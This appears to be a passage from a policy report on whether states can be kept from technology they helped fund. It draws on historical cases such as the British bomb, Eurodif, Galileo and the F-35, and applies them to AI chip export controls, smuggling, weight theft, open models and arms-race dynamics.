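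The US resumed nuclear cooperation with Britain after the Soviet Union launched the first Sputnik satellites in late 1957, which made American leaders more interested in their allies' help. Congress amended the law, and the two governments signed an agreement that took effect on 4 August 1958, according to the text in the UK government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958). The agreement mainly covered classified information on making and using nuclear weapons. The amended law allowed the US to share weapon designs only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own weapons, which in practice meant Britain. Britain's own programme therefore gave it the bomb and then helped it regain American cooperation, 12 years after Congress had ended that cooperation.

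The U.S. Code still allows an ally to receive some atomic secrets only if it is making "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence and the president decides that sharing them would not create an unreasonable risk. An ally can therefore contribute a great deal without gaining a right to the information.

### Iran and the Eurodif plant

The shah of Iran lent $1 billion in 1974 towards Eurodif, a plant in southern France that would enrich uranium for nuclear power stations. Iran also owned 40% of a Franco-Iranian company, Sofidif, which held 25% of Eurodif, according to a report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. Iran therefore indirectly owned 10% of Eurodif. It had the right to buy 10% of the plant's output, but no right to the enrichment technology, which France kept.

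Iran was the first to interrupt this arrangement. After the 1979 revolution, its new government abandoned most of the shah's nuclear programme and asked for its loan back. France did not deny the debt but claimed that Iran owed it $9 billion for refusing its share of the uranium and $5 billion for cancelling a reactor contract (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

Eurodif and Sofidif asked the French courts to freeze the repayment. In 1982 the Paris Court of Appeal refused because the money would become the public funds of a sovereign state once France returned it. France's highest civil court then upheld the companies' appeal, according to vLex's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*. Iran's sovereignty thus gave it only limited protection once its money was in France.

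The dispute also became linked to the French hostages in Lebanon. In October 1986 the two governments agreed on a repayment plan that would start with $330 million. French officials hoped Iran would then use its influence over the militants holding the hostages, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan*.

A final settlement seemed close in July 1991, when Iran's foreign minister came to Paris. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*, French newspapers said that he asked for enriched uranium at the last moment, and his French counterpart did not sign. Iran had once refused the uranium, and France said that the contract had expired in 1990. The Arms Control Association reports that the settlement at the end of 1991 gave Iran $1.6 billion for the loan and interest. Iran kept its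 indirect stake and the dividends, but it had no right to take uranium from the plant, and Eurodif never delivered any.

Iran found another source for the technology. It later told international inspectors that it had begun work on enrichment centrifuges in 1985. It bought designs and parts from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In April 2006 it announced that it had enriched uranium to the level that power stations need. That was 27 years after the revolution and more than 14 years after the settlement with France. The French refusal explains only part of this delay, since Iran had dropped its nuclear plans for several years and fought a long war with Iraq. Iran's enrichment also led to heavy sanctions and, in June 2025, Israeli and American air strikes on its plants.

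### China and Galileo

China agreed in September 2003 to put €200 million into Galileo, the satellite navigation system that the European Union was planning as an alternative to the American GPS. This was about 6% of the project's expected cost of €3.2 billion. The EU commissioner responsible gave the same €200 million figure in CORDIS's *Council endorses China's participation in Galileo*. *EU-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System* gives at least €230 million, but the official figure is probably more reliable. China had earmarked €70 million for uses of the system, and its companies won the first three contracts in July 2005. These included a road transport system and better navigation for Chinese fishing boats, according to the Taipei Times (2005).

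The treaty, published by the UK government, describes Galileo as a system for civil use. Times Higher Education's *Corrigendum for the Finalised Text of the Cooperation Agreement* (2003) lists research, manufacturing, technical standards and even security among the areas of cooperation. But Galileo would also have the Public Regulated Service, an encrypted signal that resists jamming, for European police and armed forces. Carstens reported that EU officials said from the start that China would not get access to this signal, so Europe broke no promise to China on this point.

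China had joined the Galileo Joint Undertaking, which managed the project's development phase. It lost its place in running the project when that body closed at the end of 2006 and an EU agency in which China had no seat took over. In 2007 a plan for private companies to help finance the satellites collapsed, and the EU decided to pay for them from its own budget. The EU then needed Chinese money less, and its rules for the main contracts left little room for Chinese firms. The US had also objected to China's involvement, which it saw as a danger to US security and economic interests.

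China already had its own system, BeiDou. It had launched the first two satellites in 2000, and the preamble to the Galileo treaty recognised the "advanced state" of the programme. In 2004, while still a partner in Galileo, China began work on a second generation of BeiDou, which served the Asia-Pacific region from December 2012, six years after China lost its place in Galileo. A third generation completed global coverage in 2020. China had started the programme before it was excluded from Galileo, though exclusion may have encouraged it to move faster. Galileo's own first services began only in December 2016, so China might have had to wait longer if it had relied on its partners.

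BeiDou's signals overlapped with those of Galileo's Public Regulated Service, which made it hard to jam one system in a war without also disrupting the other. EU officials called this a major security problem, according to the trade-press column *Brussels View*. Brian Weeden, a former US Air Force officer quoted in the column, thought China had chosen the frequencies as a calculated response to getting so little from Galileo. This is speculation about China's motives, and a country may also choose a band because few suitable ones are free. Still, a partner that pushes out a capable state may face problems from whatever that state builds instead.

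### Turkey and the F-35

Turkey joined the American-led F-35 programme in 1999 and committed $175 million to the aircraft's development in 2002, according to Bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia*. Under a 2007 agreement, Turkish companies would help produce the aircraft and Turkey planned to buy 100. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, formally handed over the first one in Texas in June 2018, but it stayed in the US for pilot training and never reached Turkey.

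The dispute began when Turkey agreed in 2017 to buy Russian S-400 air defence systems for about $2.5 billion. The first parts arrived on 12 July 2019, and the US announced Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme five days later. The White House feared that the S-400's radar would help Russia learn to detect the F-35, and said the aircraft "cannot coexist with a Russian intelligence collection platform" (quoted in DW's *US removes Turkey from F-35 program*, 2019). In its *Press Release Regarding the U.S.’s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019), the Turkish Foreign Ministry called this claim baseless and complained that the US had ignored its proposal for a joint working group.

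Turkey was costly to remove because its companies made more than 900 parts for the aircraft. In July 2018 the US defence secretary, James Mattis, warned that replacing them would take 18 to 24 months and delay 50 to 75 jets, according to The Defense Post. The Pentagon then began looking for other suppliers, a year before it removed Turkey. According to VOA, it expected the change to cost $500 million to $600 million, about three times what Turkey had committed to development. It also let Turkish firms finish existing contracts after its original deadline of March 2020. Turkey's role in the supply chain therefore delayed its complete exclusion but did not prevent it, and Turkish companies lost more than $9 billion in expected work.

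Congress made the decision harder to reverse. A December 2019 law bars the Pentagon from transferring F-35s, their parts or their technical data to Turkey, according to enikos.gr's *Τουρκικά ΜΜΕ για F-35* (2026). A year later the US imposed sanctions on Turkey's defence procurement agency. Six aircraft built for Turkey are still in storage in the US.

Turkey has looked for other fighters. In October 2025 it agreed to buy 20 Eurofighter Typhoons from Britain, but these lack the F-35's stealth. It is also developing its own stealth fighter, KAAN, which it began planning well before 2019. KAAN first flew in February 2024 and is not yet in service. The early aircraft use American engines, which need American export licences, so the US has some control over this project too.

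In 2026 Turkey came closer to getting the F-35 through negotiation. On 7 July President Trump said he would lift the sanctions and might sell Turkey the aircraft (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*). Two weeks later the State Department told Congress that Turkey had not met the legal conditions. On 1 December Trump said Turkey had agreed to get rid of the S-400s and that "we're going to get Turkey the F-35s".

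By early December, however, neither government had confirmed a transfer of the S-400s or a delivery date for any aircraft. Under the law, the restrictions can end only 90 days after the secretaries of defence and state certify that Turkey no longer possesses the S-400s or anything associated with them. Russia says Turkey cannot pass the systems to another country without Russian approval. The sanctions are a further obstacle because lifting them would require action by Congress, which Democrats will control from January, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump says Turkey agreed to scrap Russian S-400s* (2026).

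If the sale goes ahead, Turkey will have waited more than seven years and will return as a customer. Its manufacturers would need a separate agreement to make parts again. Turkey lost the aircraft because it accepted Russian systems in 2019. It would also have given up those systems, so the exclusion would have worked as pressure even though it was temporary.

### Why the partners could refuse

| | Britain: atomic bomb | Iran: Eurodif | China: Galileo | Turkey: F-35 |
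|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Early research and several dozen scientists | $1 billion loan | €200 million pledged | $175 million and over 900 parts |
| Promise | Shared research, and collaboration after the war | 10% of the enriched uranium | A part in the civil system | Production work and a planned 100 aircraft |
| Reason for exclusion | American secrecy law of 1946 | Revolution, then an expired contract | EU took over management and funding in 2007 | Delivery of Russian air defences in 2019 |
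| Next step | Its own bomb | Centrifuges from a smuggling network | Its own satellites | Other fighters, and talks with the US |
| Time to a substitute | 6 years | 27 years from the revolution | 6 years for a regional service, 13 for a global one | None after 7 years |

In each case the partner controlled something that the funding state's money had not bought. The US had the plants that made material for bombs, and the Quebec Agreement gave Britain only a limited claim to their designs. France had the enrichment plant on its own territory. The EU controlled the encryption of Galileo's protected signal, and the US never let Turkey's F-35s leave the country. Even if the US had delivered them, Turkey would have depended on Lockheed Martin for spare parts and software for as long as it flew them, so the US could still have weakened the fleet.

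The partners could also do without the excluded state's help. Groves thought British scientists were useful but dispensable, and the EU found the money for Galileo elsewhere. Replacing Turkey's parts was expensive, but the Pentagon had a year's head start and a very large budget. Only British uranium was hard to replace quickly, and Britain used it to get some information. A funder's leverage therefore depended on how hard its contribution was to replace.

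Legislatures helped make two of the exclusions last, because a statute usually takes longer to reverse than a leader's decision. Eisenhower wanted to share more with Britain than the 1946 Act allowed, so he needed Congress to change it. Trump wants to sell Turkey the F-35, but he has to satisfy a law from his first term.

The excluded states gained different things from the projects, depending on the work their people had done. British scientists had led groups at Los Alamos and could use what they learned there back in Britain. Turkish companies gained experience making parts for a modern fighter, which may have helped Turkey develop its own, KAAN. Iran had been a lender and shareholder, so it received dividends but no enrichment skills. A state whose sovereign fund buys shares in an AI developer is in much the same position as Iran was, while a state whose researchers work inside a joint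 project is closer to Britain.

### Why some refusals did not last

Industrial capacity explains much of the difference in how these states fared after they were shut out. Britain had experienced physicists and engineers, and China had rockets and satellites. Both had started on alternatives before their partners shut them out completely. Iran had oil money but lacked the necessary industry, and its progress depended on finding an illegal supplier. Turkey has a sizeable arms industry but has so far been unable to produce a stealth fighter, especially its engine.

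The sceptic's fourth premise is therefore right about Britain and China, and partly right about Iran. It is wrong about Turkey so far, unless a sale by the US counts as another way. Even Britain and China took six years after their exclusion to get a usable substitute. In that time a rival can build a large lead, as the US did in nuclear weapons. The premise also omits that all four states either spent far more on their alternatives than they had put into the original project or gave something up to get back in.

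### How far the cases apply to AI

Four cases are too few to estimate how often a refusal succeeds, and all four were chosen because a partner shut the state out. Most countries that paid for the F-35's development did receive aircraft, so a state that pays usually gets what it paid for while relations stay good. The best-known cases are also probably those where the excluded state recovered spectacularly. Historians give less attention to states that gave up after a refusal, which would make the premise look stronger than it is. Undiscovered thefts would bias the record the other way.

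Britain, Iran, China and Turkey were each refused by a foreign partner over which they had no legal power. The cases are therefore more relevant to an investor such as Abu Dhabi, or to a rival, than to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The four states were also allies or business partners when they joined. A government would probably be less willing to readmit a strategic rival than the US was to readmit Britain, so a rival that cannot build a substitute may be shut out for longer.

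AI also differs from these earlier technologies in that a model's weights are a file, while a bomb, an enrichment plant and a fighter are hardware. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union information about the bomb, but the Soviets still needed years to make the plutonium. A spy who copied a frontier model's weights would have the finished product, and the owner could not get it back. This makes exclusion from AI much easier to defeat by theft than the earlier exclusions.

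A state that steals a model still needs a large number of advanced chips to serve it to many users, which is the basis of American chip controls on China. Restricting chips gives the US back some of the control it had over the F-35. That control is much weaker over a state that already has enough computing power.

A state is easier to exclude when it only rents access. The US had to keep six finished aircraft in storage to deny them to Turkey, but an AI company can close an account in minutes. The state would then have no working system, which is worse than Britain's position in 1946.

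AI is advancing quickly and a copied model does not improve by itself, so a thief who wants to stay at the frontier has to steal again or learn to train models. Britain had a similar problem when the US tested a thermonuclear device a month after the first British bomb. But several companies can build capable models, they publish many of their methods, and some release their weights. An excluded state can therefore probably find an adequate substitute for the AI it was denied much sooner than Britain could for the bomb or China for Galileo. Whether a delay of a year or two would still matter depends on how much the best systems improve in that time and whether the state needs the best one.

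## Keeping AI from a rival state that shares in the research and the market

The United States and China have paid for some of the same research, and Chinese companies have spent billions of dollars on American chips. China is also the state that the US most wants to keep from leading in AI. If the sceptic's fourth premise is right, China will find another way to get any technology the US refuses to sell it. It can learn from joint research, smuggle chips, rent them abroad, make its own chips or copy finished models. So far, American controls have limited the quality of China's best models far less than the amount of AI it can run.

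### Joint research

*Fox in the Henhouse*, a September 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, identified about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon funding or support and involved a Chinese institution. They were linked to more than 300 grants. Just over half of the papers had a partner connected to China's defence research and industry. In *Containment Breach*, the committee and the House intelligence committee did the same for the Department of Energy and found about 4,350 papers, roughly half of them with defence-linked partners.

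These counts show that such collaboration is common, but not what China learned from it. A shared byline doesn't show who did which part of the work, and an author may have moved to a Chinese institution after the work was done. The committee's press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), puts the funding at more than $2.5 billion, which is the value of the American projects, not money that went to China. The papers cover many fields besides AI, including hypersonic flight and new materials.

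The committee's case studies are more persuasive. In 2006 a Duke University laboratory with air force funding made a prototype "invisibility cloak" that deflected microwaves. Ruopeng Liu, a Chinese doctoral student on the project, encouraged a collaboration with a laboratory in China, and the Duke faculty approved it. Liu allegedly also passed on unpublished work. By 2018 Chinese state media were reporting mass production of similar materials for stealth. The skills Liu had from working on the project probably mattered more than the papers, as with the British scientists at Los Alamos.

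Most of this work was legal because it was "fundamental research", which scientists normally publish and which is neither classified nor subject to export controls. When the committee reported, the Pentagon did not forbid its researchers to do such work with companies on its own list of Chinese military companies, but it tightened the rules that December. According to the committee's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*, companies on the list can no longer receive fundamental research awards, and Pentagon offices will share their risk reviews. These changes are narrower than a ban on working with those companies.

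The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wanted to go much further. His SAFE Research Act would have denied federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with institutions that are controlled by a foreign adversary and pose a security risk. The Association of American Universities (AAU) said this would end all engagement with universities in countries such as China. It also argued that the bill would duplicate safeguards that were already working. But the association of veterinary medical colleges, AAVMC (2025), supported extending a rule in the 2025 defence act that restricts Pentagon funding for research with certain institutions. Congress left the SAFE Research Act out of the defence bill it passed in December 2025.

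*From Ph.D. to PLA* argues that the label "fundamental" makes research easier to exploit. Publishing any research does that, but a Chinese laboratory can read an American paper without having a co-author on it, so a ban on collaboration would mainly stop people from learning by working together. It would do little to keep frontier AI from China, because companies train the frontier models and no longer publish many of the details. Under a ban, American laboratories could also lose some of their best researchers.

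### How the chip controls work

Chips are easier to control than ideas. Frontier models need tens of thousands of chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the real purpose of chip controls is to slow a rival's progress towards AI.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, requires a licence to export any chip above certain thresholds to China. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2022, does about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000, above the standard threshold of 4,800.

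The first broad rules, in October 2022, also limited how fast chips could exchange data with each other. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers chips with slower connections. A year later BIS replaced this limit with one on performance density, which is processing power relative to chip size, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. It also extended the licensing rules to 43 countries, to catch chips being sent on to China. Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip that met the new limits. BIS began to require a licence for the H20 too in April 2025 but relented in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip.

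The controls apply to chips made abroad with American technology, including those that Taiwan's TSMC makes for Nvidia. They also restrict sales of the machines used to make advanced chips, which limits what Chinese manufacturers can produce.

### Smuggled chips

David Peters, the official in charge of export enforcement, told Congress that "there is chip smuggling", according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China the computing power of 660,000 H100s, about a third of the country's total. The research institute is 90% confident that the figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

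Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted down for allegations that may be false and up for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. On the Chinese side, where selling these chips is legal, it multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells, and got about 700,000. The final estimate combines the two, with more weight on the export side.

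The result depends heavily on what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI's middle guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Two cases also account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in the known allegations it lists. One involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres appear to hold far fewer chips than it imported. The other involves people connected with the server maker Supermicro.

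In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. They specify at least $510 million worth that went to China over a few weeks in the spring of 2025, and say the defendants set up replica servers to fool inspectors. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against confusing these two sums, and notes that the charges are not convictions. Smuggling figures in general are easy to misread because they measure different things:

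| Source | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 (20,000 to 800,000) |
| Epoch AI | Computing power smuggled by the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| C4ADS, a non-profit that analyses trade records | Shipments it traced through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, 2023–2025 | $13.4 million |
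| SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm | Power rating of restricted chips that reached China | More than 1.5 gigawatts |

SemiAnalysis's estimate, published in November 2026, may imply much more smuggling than Epoch AI's. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts it into at least 1.5 million chips, assuming that it counts only the electricity the chips themselves use. If the estimate also covers the rest of the server and the cooling, the number of chips would be considerably lower.

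The US has few people to stop this trade. At the hearing where Peters spoke, a congresswoman said BIS had only 11 officers abroad to check where exports end up. The bureau's funding for 2025 was about $191 million, a small fraction of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case alone. The administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 posts for 2027, according to Al Bayan's *تجارة الـ 349 مليار دولار.. ثغرة السيادة في حصون واشنطن الرقمية*. But even poor enforcement makes the chips more expensive. By mid-2026, black-market prices had doubled in a few months, according to a Financial Times report cited in Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026).

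### Chips made in China

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, reportedly made 200,000 of them in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. A later Epoch AI report on whether Huawei will catch up with Nvidia estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia will make 5.9 million in 2026, and its chips are much more powerful on average. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output that year comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power.

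Memory is the main obstacle to China making its own AI chips. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor very quickly, and China makes little of it. Huawei's best chip of 2025 used processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of these foreign parts in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China supplied in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

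The chips are also several years behind. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips in each system. It may also offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia, and many models depend more on memory speed than on processing power when they run. Chinese developers have still preferred Nvidia's chips for training. Only two of 22 notable models developed solely in China by 2025 used Chinese chips, according to Expansión.

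### The H200 sales

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory. A BIS rule in January replaced the agency's usual refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, an independent laboratory in the US had to test the chips, and buyers had to screen their own customers.

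By May the US had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. None had received any, and the companies had held back after guidance from Beijing, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Nvidia later sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and several internet companies got about 10,000 chips each. But around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

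An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so Beijing was delaying nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped the shipments, without giving a reason. China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to a Georgetown University researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Two governments therefore restrict the chip trade, and at times China's restrictions have been tighter.

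### The US government's share of the sales

The US government has arranged to profit from chip sales to China. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from the weaker chips they sold there. This was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for licence applications. For Nvidia's H200 chips the government chose a 25% import tariff instead, so Nvidia had to bring them from Taiwan into the US before sending them on to China, as Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* explains. This detour reportedly made Beijing worry that someone could tamper with the chips on the way.

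The government's share of sales is too small to give it much incentive to weaken enforcement, as critics fear it will. A 25% share of the quarter's $2.4 billion in sales would be $600 million, and the real receipts were probably lower because the sales figure includes other products. Even a full year at that rate would bring in less than 0.1% of federal revenue. The money also goes to the Treasury, so the BIS officials who catch smugglers don't gain from it.

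The government earns money from licensed chip sales but nothing from smuggled chips, so a government that wanted the money would approve more sales and also pursue smugglers harder. The administration's actions fit this only in part. On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department revealed that it had broken up a smuggling network, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026). But the administration never approved Nvidia's request to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China, although those sales would have brought in much more money.

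Trade negotiations seem to have influenced enforcement more than revenue has. In September 2025 BIS closed a loophole by extending its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they own at least half of. That November, after trade talks with China, it suspended the rule for a year, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) describes. A government that uses its controls as bargaining chips lets a rival weaken them through negotiation, without smuggling anything.

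### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could usually rent advanced chips in a third country, even if it could not import them. ByteDance was already a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services by January 2025, according to Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. Malaysia was quickly adding data centres, many of them for Chinese customers.

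A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote access to advanced chips. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 750 H100s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already provide more than that have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk of smuggling.

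The limit still leaves room to train a capable model. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, so 750 of them running at 40% of that speed would do 3 × 10¹⁷. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released in December 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which these chips could complete in about five and a half months. Training OpenAI's GPT-5, which took a speculative 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would take them seven years. These times exclude the experiments that come before a final training run, but a company could also rent slightly less than the limit from each of several unconnected data centres.

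The rule may not survive in court. For years BIS had told companies that renting out computing power did not count as an export. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that it thought it needed a new law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Enforcement depends on foreign data centres finding out who owns their customers. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts, and an outsider will find it hard to check whether a rented chip is being used to recommend videos or to train a chatbot.

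### Chips for investor states

The Gulf states invest in American AI, but they are also possible routes for the technology to reach China. The US already required licences to export advanced chips to most of the Middle East when the United Arab Emirates began planning its largest data centres. American officials were particularly concerned about G42, the Abu Dhabi company that helped found MGX, because it had used equipment from Huawei. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

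In May 2025 the UAE agreed with the US to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. It also promised to finance data centres in the US at least as large as those it builds at home. That November the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

The UAE is the clearest case of an investor state's money helping it get the means to run frontier AI. But the investment that helped was part of a deal between governments, not a shareholding in an AI developer. The US can also refuse further chips if the UAE breaks the deal's conditions.

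China could gain access to chips in the UAE by smuggling them out or by renting them over the internet. Smuggling is probably less likely there than through shell companies in Southeast Asia, because a few large data centres with known owners are fairly easy to inspect. Renting the chips to Chinese customers would be simpler and harder for outsiders to detect. The November 2026 rule now applies to the UAE too, but American officials will depend on reports from companies that the country's rulers own or do business with.

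### Open models, theft and copying

A state that can't train a frontier model may still get one that someone else trained. Open models are the easiest to get because their developers publish the weights. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI reported on 29 May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

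The four-month estimate may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post that compares results on public and private tests, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune their models to well-known public tests more easily than to private ones. On Epoch AI's own test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind.

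Most of the strongest open models in Epoch AI's data come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, so a ban on open releases by American developers would do little to hold China back. The gap between open and closed models is also a rough measure of how far China trails the US, and it is much smaller than the gap in chips. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index in January 2026, close to the 150 of GPT-5, released the previous August. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth as much computing to train as GPT-5. Later developers can use methods that others have already shown to work, without paying for the failed experiments.

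Stealing the weights of a closed model would remove the gap at once. In the best-documented theft of AI secrets, Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 files between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the company's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them together, but did not include weights. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* reports that he was secretly working for two Chinese companies at the time. Google detected his uploads only in December 2023, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Developers can reduce the risk to weights by giving fewer people access to them and by limiting how much data can leave the computers that hold them, but they have to stop every attempt because a single theft is enough.

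Export law adds little protection here. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but BIS never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Even if enforced, the rule would have stopped companies from selling weights abroad but would not have stopped spies from stealing them.

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. In early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this. Developers try to prevent it by refusing customers in China, checking identities and looking for suspicious patterns of use, but a determined copier can go through intermediaries. Even then, the copier needs a good model to start from and chips to train it, and the copy is usually weaker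 on anything the copier did not ask about.

### Buying time or building a competitor

The case for denial rests on the difference in how much computing power each country has. Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, quoted in Expansión, estimates that the US would have gained 31 times as much new AI computing power as China if it had stopped all chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody had smuggled any. The actual ratio is smaller, but a country with far more chips can serve more users, run more experiments and put more AI agents to work, even if its rival has a model that is nearly as good. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

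The opposing argument is that each refusal gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on improving its chips. Park reports in *The Great Decoupling* that the investment firm Bernstein projects Nvidia's share of the Chinese market will fall from 39% in 2024 to 8% in 2026, while Huawei's will be about 50%. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* finds that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips grew almost fourteenfold between 2023 and 2025, to $4.73 billion, and forecasts that China will become self-sufficient in these chips by 2027 or 2028. Some American officials approved exports of the H200 partly because they hoped to slow this down, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

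Futurum's and Epoch AI's forecasts are more compatible than they appear. China could make enough chips to do without Nvidia and still have much less computing power than the US. Huawei's sales can also grow quickly while its output remains very small compared with Nvidia's. Some of Huawei's growth also came from foreign processors and memory that it will struggle to replace.

It's also doubtful that selling China more chips would hold Huawei back. The Institute for Progress argues that Beijing would guarantee demand for Chinese chips whatever Washington allowed, and that Huawei is limited more by a shortage of manufacturing capacity than by a shortage of customers. Beijing's treatment of the H200 supports this. China was also pursuing self-reliance before the controls, though they have probably made it more urgent. It set up its Big Fund for semiconductors in 2014, eight years before the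 first broad controls on AI chips, just as it had started BeiDou before Europe shut it out of Galileo.

The controls on manufacturing equipment and memory prolong the delay more than the controls on finished chips do. A machine that makes chips adds to China's computing power for years, while a chip that gets through adds to it only once. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei plans to introduce its first AI chips with several stacked layers of processing circuits in 2030. Stacking could partly make up for SMIC's older machines, but Nvidia will probably have been doing it for two years by then, with much denser circuits.

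## How shared funding changes an arms race

The sceptic's fifth premise starts from the idea that rivalry gives every state a reason to keep pursuing AI, whatever it has promised. This can be true even if neither rival wants to attack the other.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of it in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Two states may both want only to be left alone, but neither can be sure what the other wants now or will want in ten years. Each therefore prepares for the worst and treats the other's preparations as a reason to do more.

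Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI probably meets the second condition. A government can use the same model to find software flaws whether it wants to repair them or exploit them, and a new data centre looks the same from outside in either case. It is still unclear whether AI will make attack easier than defence.

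Jervis also argued that states cooperate more readily if they lose less when the other side cheats. Shared funding might reduce that loss, because a state that owns part of its rival's gains has less to fear from the rival's success.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams competing to develop the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

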